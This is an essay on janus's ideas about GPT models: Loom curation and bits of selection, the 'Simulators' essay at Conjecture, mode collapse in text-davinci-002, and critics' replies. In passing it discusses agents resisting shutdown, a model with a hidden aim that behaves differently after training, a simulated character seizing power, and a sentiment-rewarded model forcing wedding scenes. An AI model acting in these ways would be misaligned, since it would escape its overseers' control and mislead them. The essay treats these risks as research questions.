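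To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose that one Victorian opening in 1,000 belongs to a story about a simulation, and that a phone appears in one in 10 of those stories but only one in 10,000 of the others. Before the phone appears, the odds against a simulation story are 999 to 1. Because a phone is 1,000 times as likely in a simulation story, its appearance makes the odds about even. A single slip can change what kind of document the model is most likely to continue, and each later odd passage pushes it further the same way.

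Another example supports the account. While janus was using GPT-3 to generate documentation for Loom, the output got stuck repeating "and", then continued with "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2". GPT-3's training data included web pages about GPT-2, which often quoted its repetitive output, so a discussion of GPT-2 was a plausible continuation. These examples are still anecdotes. A proper test would run the same prompts with and without an anachronism and compare how often the story turned to dreams or simulations.

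Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the "Variant Extrusion" sample a "rigged demo". janus had spent a long time choosing among branches in Loom and picked a favorite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts of it. Some of his readers doubted that the sample showed any self-awareness. One pointed out that Harry only repeats what Quirrell has just told him, so he describes a process like the one that produced him without showing any sign that he knows this. This seems right about Harry, though Quirrell's warning that part of Harry "has dreamed the universe into existence" comes closer to self-awareness.

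### Counting the selection

Another commenter wanted to know how many branches janus had considered, because it was hard to tell how impressed to be without that number. The amount of selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so keeping one branch out of 64 takes 6 bits. Choosing one of four continuations three times in a row also takes 6 bits, but the writer has to read only 12 passages. Gwern had to read 10 to 20 times fewer poems to find a good one with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, which is a drop of roughly 3 to 4 bits per poem.

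Readers of Astral Codex Ten linked to the site's post "Quantifying curation" and explained that janus usually reports the bits of selection in a piece, adding 2 for each choice of one paragraph out of four. The "Variant Extrusion" sample had no such figure, and one reader assumed the sample was older than the code that counts the bits.

Six bits is less than the information in two random letters, so a writer who contributes only that much to a page has not written it in any ordinary sense, but it can be enough to decide what the page is about. If one continuation in 64 has its characters wonder whether they are being generated, a writer choosing among 64 will typically find one. A curated sample shows that the model can produce such a passage, and the bit count roughly indicates how often it would do so unaided.

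The count depends on which choices the writer includes. One commenter objected that adding up the choices along the finished path ignores the searching done in abandoned branches. Someone might reach a good passage with 4 bits of selection, look through 100 alternatives for a better one, and then publish the original. The path figure is still 4 bits, although the passage has now been chosen over 100 alternatives, and log₂ 100 is about 6.6. Another reader replied that janus's figure does measure the process, since it adds up every choice, but this does not answer the point about abandoned branches. The path figure is a fair guide to how readily the model produces a text, and the total number of passages examined is a better guide to how hard someone looked for it, so a careful report would give both.

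Text that the writer types in also needs counting, and one reader thought janus's figures left it out. It can be measured on the same scale. Inserting a word to which the model gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits, so it can steer a story as much as choosing one of four options five times.

Gwern later applied similar accounting to AI-generated pictures in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025). One illustration had taken 5 to 10 rounds of choosing the best of four. Gwern estimated that these choices added under 20 bits, and that the total was less than about 65, including the prompt, style settings and edits. Gwern treats these figures as upper limits because a predictable choice adds less information. For example, if three of four paragraphs are gibberish, picking the fourth reveals little about the writer's taste.

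janus opened a later essay, *Language Ex Machina*, by stating that the OpenAI model code-davinci-002 had written it, with curation on Loom and occasional small edits. janus also gave the initial prompt, which was a single heading followed by a ">" sign. According to janus, generating the many branches around the essay helped form ideas central to the writing on simulators.

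## Conjecture and the Simulators essay, 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, to do alignment research and fund it partly by selling products. Leahy had wanted to do this kind of research at EleutherAI, but its volunteers tended to skip dull work such as fixing bugs and collecting data. In the autumn of 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, offered EleutherAI his help and asked Leahy whether he had thought of starting a company. When Conjecture (2022) announced its launch in April 2022, it described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni, and Friedman was among the investors.

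The announcement names the three founders, and janus is not one of them. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) mentions five early employees without naming them. janus may well have been one of them, which would explain the "Conjecture Founder" entry in the playful profile *Janus*. janus certainly worked at Conjecture, since the two main essays of 2022 both carry a note that the work was done there. janus left late that year.

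janus's ideas were in the company's plans from the beginning. The first item on its research agenda was to treat GPT-like models as simulators of text processes called simulacra, instead of as agents with goals. The agenda promised a series of posts on this, and the first, "Simulators", appeared on generative.ink and LessWrong on September 2, 2022.

### Why the older categories fit GPT badly

Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had mostly reasoned about agents, which are systems that act to bring about some outcome. A powerful agent is dangerous because almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Researchers had also discussed oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands, and tools that do one specific job. janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is none of these, and that treating it as one leads people to expect the wrong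 things from it.

GPT-3 can certainly produce behavior that looks like an agent's. If the prompt describes a smuggler, the model writes a smuggler's plans. But it would just as readily write a character who wants to stop the smuggler, and both vanish when the scene ends. Gwern had suggested that heavy users come to see GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that such an agent should want its text to be easier to predict, and should steer the text that way if it could. GPT's training gives it no reason to. The model guesses the next token of a text that already exists, and its guesses never become part of that text, so it can't gain anything by changing it. (janus later added that Gwern had meant something subtler.)

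The oracle comparison fails because training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. A model that could only state truths would be bad at writing fiction and imitating celebrities on Twitter. janus also thought the comparison had led researchers to test GPT on single questions with single answers, even though a user can keep feeding its output back in and let a process run for hundreds of pages.

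Someone who thinks of GPT as an oracle might ask a future version for an article, published 2,000 years from now, that gives the solution to alignment. Even if the model tried to write it, it would have to produce the solution in the order an article would present it, which is probably a poor order for working it out. janus recommended prompting for a process that looks for the truth, a more general version of the advice to reason before answering.

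"Simulators" discusses tools and genies more briefly. GPT can serve as a tool for drafting an essay, and instruction-tuned models follow commands as a genie would, but a base model isn't trained specifically for either job.

The closest older category is imitation, or behavior cloning, in which a model learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. GPT also learns from recordings of people, but it learns from a vast number of them, and most useful prompts describe situations that appear nowhere in its training data. Its performance also isn't limited to the skill of the people in that data. janus's example was the Decision Transformer, which learned from random play and could then match the best methods of its kind. Random play contains some good moves, and a model that has learned which moves go with high scores can produce more of them on request.

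### The rule and what it generates

janus's alternative was to call GPT a simulator. The text so far is the state of a small world, and the model is the rule for how that world changes. Drawing a token and adding it to the text moves the world forward by one step. A simulacrum is anything that the rule carries along in this way, such as a character, a conversation or a website.

Physics has the same division between laws and the things that obey them. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics, since another student obeying the same laws may have passed. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one simulacrum failed, and a different prompt might produce one that succeeds. This would explain why people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 that earlier tests had missed.

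The comparison has a weak point, which janus acknowledged and left for a later post. A student's knowledge is stored in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics, but much of what a GPT character knows is stored in the model, which corresponds to those laws. If no prompt can get a fact out of GPT, it is reasonable to say that GPT doesn't know it.

janus called the goal of training the simulation objective. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the earlier example of the captain's letter, and suppose that authors really do continue it with "read" 50% of the time, "laughed" 30% and "burned" 20%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities pays an average penalty of 1.49 bits. A model that puts 90% on "read" and 5% on each of the others pays 2.24 bits, even though "read" is the best single guess.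 The lowest penalty goes to the model that is exactly as uncertain as the data, and text sampled from a perfect model would be statistically indistinguishable from the real thing.

Each penalty depends on the prediction, not on what happens afterwards. janus therefore expected such training to produce much less of the resource-gathering and self-protection that researchers feared from agents. janus conceded in a footnote that the separation isn't complete, since training also adjusts the model's computation at one token to help it predict later ones. That rewards planning ahead inside the model, but it doesn't reward changing the text.

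The essay's most general claim is the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. janus adapted it from the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. A strong model can simulate both good and bad chess players, while a weak model can only simulate bad ones. On this view, asking what GPT wants is like asking what physics wants, although one can sensibly ask what a particular character wants.

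This does not guarantee safety. A simulated agent can still do harm if its words reach people or machines that act on them. The thesis also depends on a condition janus stated at the start, that the model is "inner-aligned", meaning it has actually learned to predict. A network might instead have learned some other aim that happened to require good predictions during training. It could get the same training scores and then behave differently when that served its aim. janus listed how to test for this among the open questions, so the essay describes an ideal predictor and applies to GPT only to the extent that GPT resembles one.

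GPT-3 wrote some of the essay. janus gave it definitions of agents, oracles, genies and tools, and it completed the entry for simulators by describing a system "optimized to generate realistic models". janus offered this as a fun way to check that the name suggested the right idea. The completion is only weak evidence that it did, because janus had also prompted GPT-3 with an early outline of the essay.

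### What the essay took from 2021

Much of this was already familiar to janus. *Multiversal views on language models* had described language models as a first approximation of a virtual reality generator. The phrase comes from David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, who imagined a machine that could render every possible physical environment. The paper also made the point that a text fits many different presents. The essay restates this as the claim that GPT's simulations are "lazily-rendered", with details filled in only when the text requires them.

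The "superposition of authors" came from the prompting guide. In "Simulators", the fictional characters have a virtual author, whose intentions may be quite different from theirs. For example, the author may make a villain's plan fail for the sake of the story. The philosopher David Chalmers had expressed a similar idea soon after GPT-3's release, when he compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. janus later wrote that the ideas had mostly formed about two years before the essay.

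The 2021 papers were mainly about better prompts and writing tools. "Simulators" extended their picture of language models to much more powerful ones and added an argument with alignment theory about which of the field's fears and plans would still apply. It also gave the names "simulator" and "simulacrum" to a distinction people had been making case by case.

### Instruction-tuned GPT-3

While janus was writing about pure predictors, OpenAI was already selling a newer model, text-davinci-002, that had instruction tuning. janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in November 2022, collects cases where this model gave nearly the same output every time. When prompted with "are bugs real?", it generated a reply that there was no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%.

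One example was the model's strong tendency to answer 63, which Astral Codex Ten had described, but 63 was the most likely answer for only one wording of the request. When janus asked for an integer between 0 and 100, the most likely answer was 97. The probability of the top answer ranged from about 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. The base model's probabilities were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than other numbers.

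People are bad at picking random numbers, so the tuned model's lopsided choices might have been a good imitation of a person. janus tested this by having the prompt attribute the number to a fair die. The model still had a strong favorite, usually the highest number. Its choices were much more even when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, and on that prompt they were more even than the base model's.

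janus found that raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference and that 1.9 soon produced gibberish. If tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature, raising the setting should have restored the variety. A made-up example shows how a higher temperature can produce mostly nonsense instead. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.9%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1%. At a temperature of 1.9, the first token falls to about 30%, but the sensible alternatives rise only to 8%, and nonsense makes up the other 62%.

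The model also returned to its usual endings after janus edited its text. When janus rewrote the second sentence of the answer about bugs to call them "mere shadows", the model still produced the same final sentence, word for word. janus called such endings attractors. They also appeared in fiction, as in a story whose narrator, a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot, kept walking out when the plot had barely begun.

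One commenter gave a sensible explanation for the uniform answers to factual questions, though it doesn't cover the lawyer or the die. If an assistant gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, its developers want it to answer "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five.

janus had originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model practices producing text and a score based on people's ratings rewards it. This turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by a different method, further training on highly rated samples, and janus added a correction and apologized for helping to spread the mistake. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models.

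But reinforcement can also cause it. janus retold a story from OpenAI about a model that was rewarded too much for positive sentiment and turned every prompt into a wedding party. In one case, it inserted a section break and started the party in a new scene.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested the range of authors a model can imitate, which is closer to janus's own interest. In 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to take on different perspectives. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's site, suggests that developers accept this because tuning improves the typical answer, and a user who sees a few answers won't notice that thousands of them are alike.

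These results limit the essay's scope. janus wrote that where the collapse occurred, text-davinci-002 behaved more like "a coherent goal-directed agent" than a simulator, but janus did not claim to know what that meant.

### Objections and replies

Some LessWrong readers thought that "simulator" added nothing to "next-token predictor". Saying that GPT-4 gave an answer because it was simulating someone who would give that answer doesn't explain much. Defenders largely granted that the word adds no accuracy, but said its advantage is speed. One experienced GPT user found the essay obvious on first reading, but later found that the name could replace a separate argument against each of several mistakes, such as treating one prompt's result as the model's full ability. janus agreed that the essay mostly said obvious things. Speed seems a fair defense of "simulator" as vocabulary, but defending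 it this way means giving up any claim to a theory of how the model works.

A more serious criticism was that the frame leads to wrong predictions. One reviewer gave the example of a document that contains a hash, a scrambled code computed from some text, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text and easily computed the hash, but a model reading the document in order has to recover the text from the hash, which is practically impossible. Simulating the writer's steps perfectly would not help. The reviewer concluded that much of what GPT does must be ordinary problem-solving rather than simulation of whoever wrote the text.

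The reply was that janus had never claimed the model contains a working copy of the writer. The simulation is the text changing token by token, and the essay leaves open how the model chooses each token. The reviewer then asked what the frame rules out, since AlphaZero, the game-playing program, also moves a game forward one state at a time. A defender answered that AlphaZero can't take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves and continue in Carlsen's style, because it learned to win, not to match a record of play. A base model would attempt to continue in his style, though it might not succeed.

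This is a good answer, and it suggests a usable rule of thumb, which is to work out what kind of process probably produced the text so far and expect the model to continue as that process would. The rule fails when the process can do something the model can't, as with the hash. It also applies less closely to models that know more than any single writer.

The reviewer had also met people who inferred from the essay that language models could never outperform humans, or that making them larger was safe. The essay supports neither conclusion, since janus argues against a human ceiling when discussing imitation, and the essay's condition about inner alignment leaves open whether larger models are safe. Still, janus's description of GPT as learning the "physics" of its training data makes the comparison easy to take too literally.

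The objection that has grown most with time is that few people now use a model trained only to predict text. Scott Alexander discussed this on Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. He had assumed that human feedback turned GPT from a simulator into something like an oracle or a genie. He changed his mind after reading the blogger nostalgebraist, who described ChatGPT as GPT simulating one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". In this account, training penalizes the model for playing bad characters until it plays only the good one. ChatGPT also says it is a language model because that is what the character would say, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if training had rewarded that.

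Alexander thought a model could still be dangerous in two ways. The character it simulates might have bad goals, or take a good one too far, like a helper who seizes power to help more people. The model might also simulate an agent that nobody asked for. For example, answering a question about the best way to get paperclips could mean simulating something that cares only about paperclips. He wasn't sure that any of this improved on thinking about agents directly.

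The simulator frame can still apply to chat models if we read them as simulating a single character, but this reading doesn't fit all of janus's evidence. For example, a helpful assistant has no obvious reason to make a fictional lawyer quit. Training seems to have changed the simulator's rule as well as the choice of character, and "Simulators" explains little about how.

### Later standing

In a review less than three months after the essay's publication, Conjecture judged that it was popular and had probably sharpened people's intuitions, but that researchers who already knew GPT-like models well had not found it helpful. Conjecture also thought it had spent too many months on a single post. The company criticized nearly all its work in that review, and wrote that most of it had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

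janus was no more sentimental. A later comment describes frustration at being asked to keep defending old ideas, and adds that if "Simulators" turned out to be janus's most significant contribution, that would mean having "failed abysmally". The planned series mostly went unwritten. The vocabulary spread anyway, and a paper in Nature, "Role play with large language models", presented much the same picture to a scientific audience.

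An admirer wrote the October 2025 LessWrong preface to janus's collected posts, but concedes that training with human feedback "foiled" some of the old frameworks and made janus rethink them. The preface defends the essay mainly by arguing that developers still begin with a base model, which supplies most of a chatbot's knowledge and the first version of its assistant character. Further training then makes that character stable. The admirer recalls that GPT-4's base model was fairly hard to keep in the role of a truly helpful assistant for long, so the later training must do more than select a character that already existed in full. By the time of the preface, janus had turned mostly to the personalities and welfare of chat models.
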